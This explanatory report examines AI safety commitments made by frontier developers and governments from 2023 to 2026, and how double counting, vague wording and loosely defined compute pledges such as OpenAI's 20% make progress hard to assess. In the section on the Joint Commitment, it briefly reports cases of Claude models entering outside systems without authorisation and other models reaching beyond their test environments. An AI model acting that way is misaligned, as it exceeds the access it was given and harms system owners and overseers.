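# Double counting and vagueness in AI safety commitments and progress reports

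## Who has made AI safety commitments, and who reports on them

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by a named body, usually a company or a government, that it will do or refrain from doing something to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable systems, known as frontier models, have made many such commitments. Some appear in summit declarations or codes of practice and others in companies' own policies, and a few US states have written similar duties into law. A document that contains commitments is called an instrument. Companies, governments and outside researchers also publish reports on how well the signatories have kept their commitments. These reports are hard to interpret, partly because several instruments contain much the same commitment and partly because many commitments are worded so loosely that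 nobody can say what would break them.

For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has signed at least four documents that deal with outside testing. In July 2023 it promised the White House that it would do internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it agreed to take outside evaluations into account where appropriate. In September 2026 it signed a White House accord that provides for independent audits, and in November 2026 it signed a declaration in Paris in which developers promised to support testing by independent evaluators. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also signed all four.

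Officials and executives presented most of these signings as a beginning. The White House called the first set of commitments "an important first step" in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The British government called the Seoul commitments "a historic first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. After the September 2026 signing, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters "this is a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

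The four promises differ somewhat. A red team attacks a model, an evaluator measures what the model can do, and an auditor checks what a company has said about itself. Still, one contract with one testing firm could serve as evidence for most of them, so counting announcements will give a larger number than counting tests. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, less than a month before the Seoul signing, three of the four had yet to give the British government's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited.

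### The instruments in date order

The White House commitments of July 2023 were the first major set that leading AI companies made to a government. Seven companies signed first: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The eight commitments cover red-teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to address large problems such as climate change. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without any detail on who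 would do the auditing.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House commitments exist in two versions. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without taking on any duties under the July version, while the same release would bring in all of them under the September version.

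In October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of talks known as the Hiroshima process. The code lists voluntary actions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has run a reporting scheme for the code since February 2025. Developers answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

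The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed, and their main promise was to publish safety frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The British government last updated its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025 to add organisations to the list of signatories, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives the total as 20.

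The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code sets out one way to meet duties that are compulsory under the EU's AI Act, so companies that don't sign must meet those duties another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The February 2026 summit in India produced two texts that are easy to confuse. Governments issued the New Delhi Declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk. Companies made their own New Delhi commitments on sharing aggregate data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages.

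California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and comparable laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The Trump administration has preferred requests and agreements at the federal level. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

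On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism. In early December the White House published dates for the plan, starting with 31 December 2026. LaCasse describes these as binding deadlines with unknown consequences for missing them in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, while Stan (2026) writes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary. The September reports list xAI and Stan lists SpaceX for the same signatory, so merging the lists without checking would give seven companies instead of six.

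The signatories and text of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, are even harder to establish. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, and notes that the list is open and changing. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine governments and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version omits it. Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

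The Dumfries House Principles are the most recent example, published on 4 December 2026 after talks that King Charles III convened, but it is doubtful that they are commitments. LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the talks, refers only to participants, and in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) it disclaims any aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

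### What remains in force

Voluntary instruments seldom have an end date, so for most of them "in force" means only that the signatories have not withdrawn. The position in early December 2026 is this:

| Instrument | Legal character | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | Not withdrawn; due to lapse when regulations on the same issues take effect |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Voluntary | Current, with reporting through the OECD |
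| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Current |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Current; the law's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | Voluntary | Current |
| California law | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
| New York and Illinois laws | Binding | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Voluntary | Current; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
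| Paris Call, November 2026 | Voluntary | Current, list of signatories still changing |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Statement of principles | Just published |

The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments in the first row, which companies had made to the Biden White House, as Wang and colleagues observe. It is less clear whether the companies still consider those commitments to be in force. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies about this for *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection and Scale AI replied that they would keep to the commitments, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to two posts in which its chief executive congratulated Trump. The commitments may also have lapsed under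 their own lapsing clause, because California now regulates some of the same issues and the 2023 wording leaves open whether a state law is enough to end them.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Two kinds of company document come up often in arguments over whether a developer has kept its word. One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might commit that if a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, it will tighten security around the weights and delay release until certain safeguards work. Because a framework contains its own commitments, a company that published one to satisfy the Seoul commitments fulfilled one commitment by making a series of new ones.

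A system card is a developer's report on a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. Readers use it to check whether the developer followed its safety framework, since the card should contain the results of any tests promised in the framework. The weakness of this check is that the same company writes both documents.

One system card can legitimately help meet several sets of commitments. Wang and colleagues divided the White House commitment on public reporting into seven items, including capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety evaluations, and a thorough card could cover all seven. The same card might also meet the promise in the Paris Call to disclose capabilities and known risks. Writing a second card would help nobody, and using the same one for both commitments is a problem only if someone counts it as two achievements.

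### Four kinds of report

A self-report is a company's own account of what it has done. Google published updates on its White House commitments in 2023. Salesforce did so in autumn 2024 and reported better red-teaming and less toxic output from one feature, according to FedScoop. The company can draw on facts that no outsider sees, but it also decides what to leave out. A list of actions also doesn't show whether the pledge caused them. FedScoop noted that the companies were likely already working on many of the areas in the 2023 commitments.

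Governments publish progress reports on their own actions or on what companies have done under a pledge the government arranged. The 2023 commitments had no regular reports of this kind, because the White House set up no mechanism to monitor them or inform the public about progress. The 2026 Joint Commitment does have a federal task force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its December announcement set deadlines for what should happen. A government that brokered a pledge also has its own reasons for wanting the pledge to look successful.

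A scorecard grades several companies or governments against a common list of indicators. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so the company might still have done the work without disclosing it. Not disclosing can be sensible on some subjects, such as how a company guards against theft by insiders.

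An audit is an examination by an independent checker who compares a company's claims or conduct with set criteria, normally with access to records that the public cannot see. The auditor's stated conclusion, with its level of confidence, is called assurance. Testing a model is narrower, and neither an audit nor a test forces anyone to act on the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, said that outside assessments may become a formality without measurement standards and a rule that companies must fix the problems assessors find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Under the Joint Commitment, company boards are supposed to supply some of the pressure to act. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the companies' directors would independently review the auditors' reports.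 The signatories have until 31 December to hire the auditors, but Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Double counting, vagueness and auditability

Double counting means treating one thing as two or more. In a restatement, a company announces an old promise again without adding a duty to it. In double crediting, a company counts one action separately towards each of several commitments. In double claiming, two bodies, such as a company and the government that funded it, each report the same action as their own contribution.

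A commitment is vague when nobody can say in advance what would count as breaking it. In the Government.nl copy of the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that changes nothing could plausibly claim to comply. Some looseness may be justified, because nobody in 2023 knew which tests would matter in 2026, and Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and work across different legal systems. But they also found the White House commitments too vague to score as written. One of those commitments was to empower trust and safety teams, and two honest people could disagree about whether the same company had done so.

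A commitment is auditable if an outsider could detect a breach. Someone must be able to say beforehand what would count as a breach, the evidence must exist and be available to the outsider, and competent checkers should reach the same verdict from it. A promise to hire an auditor by a given date comes close to meeting these conditions, provided the company will show the contract.

Legislators rely on these claims when they decide whether a law is necessary. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, and a member of Congress who mistook each signing for a new duty would overestimate what the commitment contains. A hospital or bank choosing a supplier needs to know whether anyone outside the supplier has tested the particular model, and it cannot learn that from a long list of signatures. The governments behind the Paris Call promised confidential channels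 for whistleblowers, but an engineer who sees a colleague skip a safety test must first work out whether the company ever promised to run it.

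## Counting commitments without counting any twice

A member of Congress who wants to know what the September 2026 signing added can find out with the relevant texts and a spreadsheet. The four steps, in order, are to collect the texts, split them into single commitments, match the duplicates, and mark what each new text adds. Splitting and matching require most of the judgement, and two careful people can reach quite different totals from the same documents. Anyone who publishes a total therefore needs to publish the counting rules they used.

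### Collecting the texts

News reports are a poor substitute for the documents when counting commitments, because they can give the same document different names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the title of the September document as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Both names refer to one two-page document that President Trump posted on his social network, so a list compiled from headlines could easily count it twice. The signatories' names vary too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, a third name for it alongside xAI and SpaceX.

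Reports can also get the wording wrong. Duball writes that the companies agreed to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in intended ways". Free Press Journal and Tom's Hardware both print "unintended ways", which is surely correct, since Duball's wording would forbid models from doing what their developers wanted.

A new announcement may contain no new commitment text. In July 2024 the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), whose full title mentions an "additional major voluntary commitment". This referred to Apple signing the 2023 commitments. The right entry in the spreadsheet is one more signatory to an existing instrument, and the count of commitments stays the same.

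Some texts are not public. In August 2026 the White House went through a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Such a document should be entered in the spreadsheet as "not public" with the number of commitments left blank, because a zero would imply that someone had read it and found no commitments.

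### Splitting a text into single commitments

Political scientists who study whether parties keep their election promises had to decide long ago what to count. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Thomson, Royed and colleagues compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome, and a researcher could clearly tell whether that had occurred. "We will build a hospital in this town" meets this definition, but "We will stand up for families" does not.

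The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks whether governments keep the promises they make at G7 summits, uses a somewhat different unit. It defines a commitment as a discrete, specific statement of future action towards an identified target, and it counts each target as a separate commitment even when the leaders propose one set of measures to reach them all. It then scores members on selected commitments as −1 for failure, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and +1 for full compliance.

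The difference matters for sentences like the first in the Joint Commitment's list of duties. Free Press Journal quotes it as saying that companies will "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment means how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.) Someone counting actions would find one commitment, to monitor. Someone counting targets might find three, one for each type of threat. Someone who wanted a larger number could also separate capabilities from alignment and training from deployment, which would give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

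The number of 2023 White House commitments also depends on what is counted. There are eight headings, 30 scoring indicators and 16 signatories, so multiplying headings by signatories gives 128 commitments, and multiplying indicators by signatories gives 480. Each of these figures is defensible, but an official who quoted 8 for one instrument and 128 for the next would be comparing different things.

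A workable unit for counting AI safety commitments is one action on one object by one company. A sentence joined by "and" contains two commitments if a company could do the first half and skip the second. Threat areas introduced with "areas like" don't get separate entries, because they only illustrate a duty and the drafters could have listed others.

Opinions are excluded at this stage because nobody can keep or break them. One example is the statement, which Mascellino reports is in the September document, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Dumfries House Principles, of which LaCasse counts ten, need a line-by-line check before any of them is counted.

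### The kinds of double counting

Carbon accounting has faced this problem for longer. A country or company that cuts its emissions can sell a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it cuts, and the buyer can count that credit towards its own climate target. *Double Counting and the Paris Agreement Rulebook* (Schneider, Duan and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) distinguishes three ways the same tonne can be counted twice. Double issuance occurs when two credits exist for the same tonne. Double use occurs when someone counts the same credit towards a target twice. Double claiming occurs when the selling country and the buyer both count the same cut towards their targets.

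Schneider and colleagues were writing about emissions, and the counterparts below for safety commitments are this reference's own analogy.

| Carbon accounting | Safety commitments | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Double issuance | Restatement | A company makes the same commitment in two documents |
| Double issuance | Nesting | A company makes a narrow commitment that a broader one already covers |
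| Double use | Double crediting | A company reports one action as the fulfilment of two commitments and counts it each time |
| Double claiming | Double claiming | Two bodies each report one action as their own |

Before introducing new material on safety frameworks, the 2024 Seoul commitments restate the 2023 White House commitments. The signatories undertook to implement a list of current best practices that covers the same eight subjects in the same order, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. For a company such as Google, which had signed both documents, adding the two would count all eight subjects twice. The repetition still had a purpose, because the Seoul signatories included companies from Asia and the Middle East that had not signed the White House commitments.

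Nesting is harder to spot because the wording usually differs. A company that has promised to red-team its models for national security risks, including biological ones, adds little by later promising to red-team them for biological risks. The later promise may add something if it includes a date or a named tester.

Double counting can compound when several bodies claim the same action and each credits it to several commitments. In autumn 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Both institutes and Anthropic legitimately reported the test, but a reader who added up the tests in their reports would count three instead of one. The test was also relevant to the White House commitment on external red-teaming and the Seoul commitment on outside evaluations. If each report listed it under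 both, one test would produce six entries. Identifying every action by the model, the tester and the dates, and counting each identifier once, avoids this. Scorecards that credit one document under several headings can create the same problem in grades, and double claiming is particularly hard to untangle when several donors have pooled their money.

The comparison with carbon is limited because commitments, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, are not interchangeable. Once an accountant has removed the duplicates, the remaining tonnes add up to a meaningful quantity. A net count of five commitments means only that a company has made five distinct commitments, and does not measure how much safer anyone is.

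### Outside testing, counted in full

Outside testing makes a good worked example because four instruments cover it and three companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have signed all four. The table lists every duty that involves someone outside the company testing a model or checking how the company controls it. It excludes rewards for members of the public who report flaws, and outside reviews of computer security, both of which would need their own tables. In the EU code, systemic risk means roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

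| No. | Instrument | Operative words | Single commitment | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White House 2023 | "external red-teaming of models or systems" | Have outsiders attack models to find weaknesses | None |
| 2 | Seoul 2024 | "internal and external red-teaming" | Have outsiders attack models to find weaknesses | 1 |
| 3 | Seoul 2024 | "external evaluations as appropriate" | Consider outsiders' results when assessing risk | None |
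| 4 | Seoul 2024 | "how, if at all, external actors" | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk and the company's safety framework | None |
| 5 | EU code 2025 | "independent external evaluators" | Have outsiders evaluate models for systemic risk, with exceptions | 1 |
| 6 | EU code 2025 | "adequate free access" | Let outside evaluators study models after release, with exceptions | None |
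| 7 | EU code 2025 | "as appropriate, external assurance" | Have outsiders check the company's risk procedures, where appropriate | None |
| 8 | Joint Commitment 2026 | "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Have outsiders assess whether the company's controls work | 7 |

The gross count is the number of rows, which is 8. To get the net count, merge the rows that describe the same kind of action on the same kind of object. Rows 1, 2 and 5 all have outsiders testing a model, and red-teaming is one of the methods the EU code accepts for an evaluation. Rows 7 and 8 both have outsiders checking the company's own safety arrangements. That leaves five distinct commitments. The overlap rate is the share of the gross count that disappears in the merging:

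overlap rate = 1 − (net count ÷ gross count) = 1 − 5/8 = 37.5%

A little over a third of the outside-testing commitments in these four documents duplicate another, but the rate depends heavily on the matching rule. It would fall to zero under a much stricter rule that merged two rows only if a company that kept the earlier commitment would automatically have kept the later one. Row 2 would then count separately because the Seoul definition of frontier AI includes models that only match the best, which the White House text of July 2023 left out. Row 5 would count separately because the EU code sets conditions on who qualifies as an evaluator, and row 8 because it lacks the "as appropriate" of row 7.

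At the other extreme, someone could use whole documents as the unit. All four deal with outside testing, so the gross count would be 4, the net count 1 and the overlap rate 75%.

The middle rule is the most useful of the three for this purpose. Counting whole documents hides the difference between testing a model and checking a company's controls, and a company could do either without the other. Under the strict rule, hardly anything counts as a restatement, because drafters nearly always change something. But those changes are worth recording in a further column that shows what each duplicate adds, such as a wider scope or a firmer verb.

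Row 3 of the table would fail the test from election research because it commits a company to "consider" outside results, and an observer cannot see whether it has done so. Without row 3, the gross count is 7, the net count is 4 and the overlap rate rises to 43%. Counting a vague commitment that no other row repeats therefore makes the set look more varied than it is.

The result also varies by company. xAI did not sign the White House commitments of 2023, so row 1 drops out, leaving xAI with seven gross commitments, five net ones and an overlap rate of 29%. Meta refused the EU code, so it has five gross commitments (rows 1 to 4 and row 8), four net ones and an overlap rate of 20%. A published overlap rate for "the industry" would average companies in quite different positions.

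### What the Joint Commitment added

Press coverage of the September 2026 document focused on its four layers of controls and audits. Under the rule above, these layers contain seven commitments, and a separate commitment to meet regularly on standards makes eight. This table compares them with the three earlier instruments, for a company that had signed all three.

| Part | Single commitment | Nearest earlier commitment | What is new |
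|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment | Seoul: assess risks throughout a model's life | Little |
| Layer 1 | Ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | EU code: keep systemic risks at an acceptable level | A specific result |
| Layer 2 | Have an internal team check that controls work | EU code: internal assurance | Little |
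| Layer 2 | Have that team see that problems are fixed | EU code: plan remedies for lapses | A fix instead of a plan |
| Layer 3 | Have outsiders assess whether controls work | EU code: external assurance "as appropriate" | No "as appropriate" |
| Layer 4 | Have an independent board committee oversee the work and receive reports | EU code: oversight by a board committee or other independent body | Little |
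| Layer 4 | Have that committee ensure that problems are fixed | None as specific | A duty on directors |
| Closing text | Meet regularly to set standards and best practices | White House 2023: set up or join a forum for shared standards | Little |

On this reading, four of the eight commitments repeat earlier ones, two are firmer versions of earlier ones, and two are new. Another reader might classify one or two differently. The commitment on hacking, for example, arguably falls under the EU code's general duty to keep systemic risks acceptable. It still deserves its own entry because an observer could tell if it had been broken. Mascellino connects its wording with incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without authorisation during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond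 their test environments.

The duty on directors matters because the internal team and the outside auditor can both find a problem that managers would rather leave alone. Layer 4 makes an "independent committee of the board of directors" responsible for getting it fixed. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" in layer 3 leaves open what sort of firm the companies may hire, which affects how much the assessment is worth.

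Meta never took on the EU code's duties on assurance and oversight, and at Seoul it had promised only in general terms to assign roles and resources for managing risk. For Meta, everything in layers 2, 3 and 4 is substantially new, as is the commitment on hacking, which makes six new commitments out of eight. OpenAI signed the same document on the same day and took on two wholly new commitments, so a reporter who called the document either a breakthrough or a repeat would be wrong about one of the two companies.

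The federal task force's December announcement needs no new rows, because it adds dates to duties already in the spreadsheet. According to Stan, the signatories have a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors and January dates for control standards and board reviews. Dates make duties much easier to check, but counting these three as further commitments would be double counting. It is better to add a column for deadlines and record when each one appeared.

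### Actions that would have happened anyway

A commitment can be newly written without changing what the company does. Additionality is the part of an action that would not have happened without the commitment. The overlap rate does not measure additionality because it only compares texts with one another.

The simplest way to check whether a commitment led to an action is to compare their dates. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House external red-teaming. Similarly, Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the May 2024 Seoul summit, where they committed to publish one. Signing therefore can't have caused any of these three frameworks, although the approaching summit may have influenced Google DeepMind's. Meta,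 Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, around the deadline that the Seoul signatories had set themselves. That timing is some evidence that the commitment affected them, but not proof, because their competitors' example and the coming EU rules also gave them reasons to publish.

The Joint Commitment's undertaking to meet regularly on standards looks weak by this test. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. A standards body that came out of those talks would satisfy the undertaking, but the undertaking did not prompt the talks.

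A second check is to look at companies that didn't sign. If they take the same step at about the same time, the commitment probably wasn't the cause. This comparison is difficult because frontier developers watch one another closely. There are also few of them, and most have signed most commitments, so the comparison group may be one or two companies in unusual circumstances.

Some commitments that fail these checks should still stay on the list, because a promise to continue a good practice can protect it when it becomes inconvenient. Time pressure, for example, threatens testing. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which was then done without appropriate security checks. A company that has publicly committed to testing has to explain itself if it stops, unlike one that tested by habit. A progress report should therefore keep two claims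 separate. "We continued our outside tests" may be worth reporting, but "the accord led to outside tests" needs evidence of what the company was doing beforehand.

### The case for overlapping commitments

Companies have a reasonable defence of this repetition. Writing separate safety frameworks for the Seoul commitments and the EU code would take time from the people who run the tests, and the documents could diverge until staff no longer knew which one to follow. A single framework that satisfies both is easier for staff to follow. Outsiders also have only one text to read and can compare companies that work to the same standard.

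Governments also benefit from overlap. A regulator that borrows wording from an existing code can rely on testing methods that companies already know. Similarly, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). If Congress did that, a comparison of the texts might show nearly 100% overlap, but the law could still matter a great deal because it could extend duties from a few states to the whole country. Likewise, moving a commitment from a voluntary accord into a statute adds a penalty even if the wording stays the same. The spreadsheet needs a column for legal force, or it will record changes like these as restatements.

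The defence is weaker when companies cite a shared document for a rule it doesn't satisfy. A report from an outside red team can show that testers failed to make a model explain how to build a weapon, but not that the company's monitoring would detect the model breaking into another firm's servers, which is the sort of question an assessment under layer 3 would have to answer. Citing the report for both duties would therefore be a more serious kind of double crediting, because the second duty would remain undone. A reader can check for this by asking, for each commitment, whether the document would satisfy it if no other commitment existed.

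If the document passes that check, the overlap is misleading only when someone adds up the citations or presents the repeated parts as new. A company can avoid both by writing that it commissioned one outside evaluation in March, which serves its White House, Seoul and EU commitments, and that it ran a similar one the year before.

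## Adding up pledged money and computing power

A pledge of money is hard to check, even when it includes a number, unless the reader knows the amount, the base (what a percentage is a percentage of), the period, the payer, which spending qualifies, and whether the money is new. A company that promises "10% for safety" might mean a tenth of this year's research budget or a tenth of its profits in 2030.

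### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning such systems, or "superintelligence alignment". Compute means computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

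| What must be fixed | What OpenAI wrote in 2023 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | Nothing |
| Base | Compute secured by July 2023 | How much that was, and whether it included chips on order |
| Period | Four years, so until July 2027 | How much in each year |
| Payer | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Qualifying use | Superintelligence alignment | Which teams' work counts |
| New or existing | The team's work comes on top of existing safety work | Whether the compute does too |

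*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The source listed three possible readings: 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with the bulk in the fourth year.

To see how far apart these readings are, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year after that.

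| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 20% of the 2023 base each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 base each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's total | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

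Even on the most generous of the three readings, the share shrinks quickly because the base stays fixed while the total grows. If the total multiplies by *g* each year, the share in year *n* is:

share = 20% ÷ *g*^(*n* − 1)

If the total tripled each year, the share would fall from 20% in the first year to 6.7%, 2.2% and then 0.7% in the fourth. If the total only doubled each year, the share would still fall to 2.5% by the fourth year.

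Many people understood OpenAI's promise in the way shown in the last row of the table, although that is not a fair reading of what OpenAI wrote. Members of the US Senate (2024) asked in a letter whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, and the headline on Kahn's article has "20% of its computing power". In the example, the same promise could lead one person to expect 800 units and another to expect 20.

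### Whether OpenAI delivered it

In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

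OpenAI could have had a good reason to start slowly, since a new team of about 25 people may not be able to use a fifth of a large company's chips. But OpenAI refused requests from the team for more computing power, which counts against that explanation.

In April 2026 Tech Brew reported a New Yorker finding that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Older chips do less computing, so a share measured in chips would overstate the team's share of actual computing. But the back-loaded reading allows so small a share in the early years, and under it OpenAI could still keep the commitment by providing the rest before July 2027, with other teams doing the work.

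OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but it did reply to the senators. Its letter said that it had committed "at least 20 percent" of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period, and that this had always been meant for safety efforts across the company. NDTV (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the commitment on social media. OpenAI had some basis for saying the commitment was company-wide, since the 2023 announcement mentioned many teams. However, "AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment. It includes work on current products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate from the new team's work. The letter also replaced the original end date with a "multi-year period".

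The evidence supports the charge that the team OpenAI presented as its main bet on the problem got far less than 20%, which is a narrower charge than critics usually make. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company as a whole is keeping the commitment, because its reply to the senators did not disclose how much compute it had allocated so far.

OpenAI has since published a second 20% figure, with a different base. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". (Inference means running a trained model.) The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If that share were a tenth, the monitoring would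 take 2% of the total. Such monitoring might count towards the 2023 commitment as OpenAI described it in 2024, but it fits the original wording much less well.

### The AI Safety Fund

Pledged money is easier to add up than computing power in one way, because dollars don't become obsolete as chips do. The main difficulty is double claiming, because several funders often pay into the same fund and each can announce the total.

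The AI Safety Fund is a small example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to pay for independent research on testing advanced models. All four published the same joint announcement of "over $10 million" from the companies and four philanthropic partners, which is reproduced in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that 11 grantees had received more than $5 million from the fund.

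The companies announced a single fund and the grants came out of it, so the correct total is a little over $10 million. Someone who entered $10 million for each company and then added the grants would get $45 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* still gave the fund's size as "$10 million+" in August 2026, although in 2023 the founders had expected other partners to add more.

Neither the announcement nor the Forum's page breaks the total down, so it is impossible to work out what any one company gave. The fund belongs in a spreadsheet as a single entry, with the individual contributions marked "not published". Nothing suggests that the eight funders paid equal shares, which would be $1.25 million each. The original total was also not entirely firm. According to a footnote, one of the philanthropies, the Packard Foundation, intended to contribute but had not formally committed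 the money.

The companies also described the fund as an important part of fulfilling their White House commitment to help outsiders find and report flaws, which is fair as long as nobody counts the $10 million twice.

### The Alignment Project

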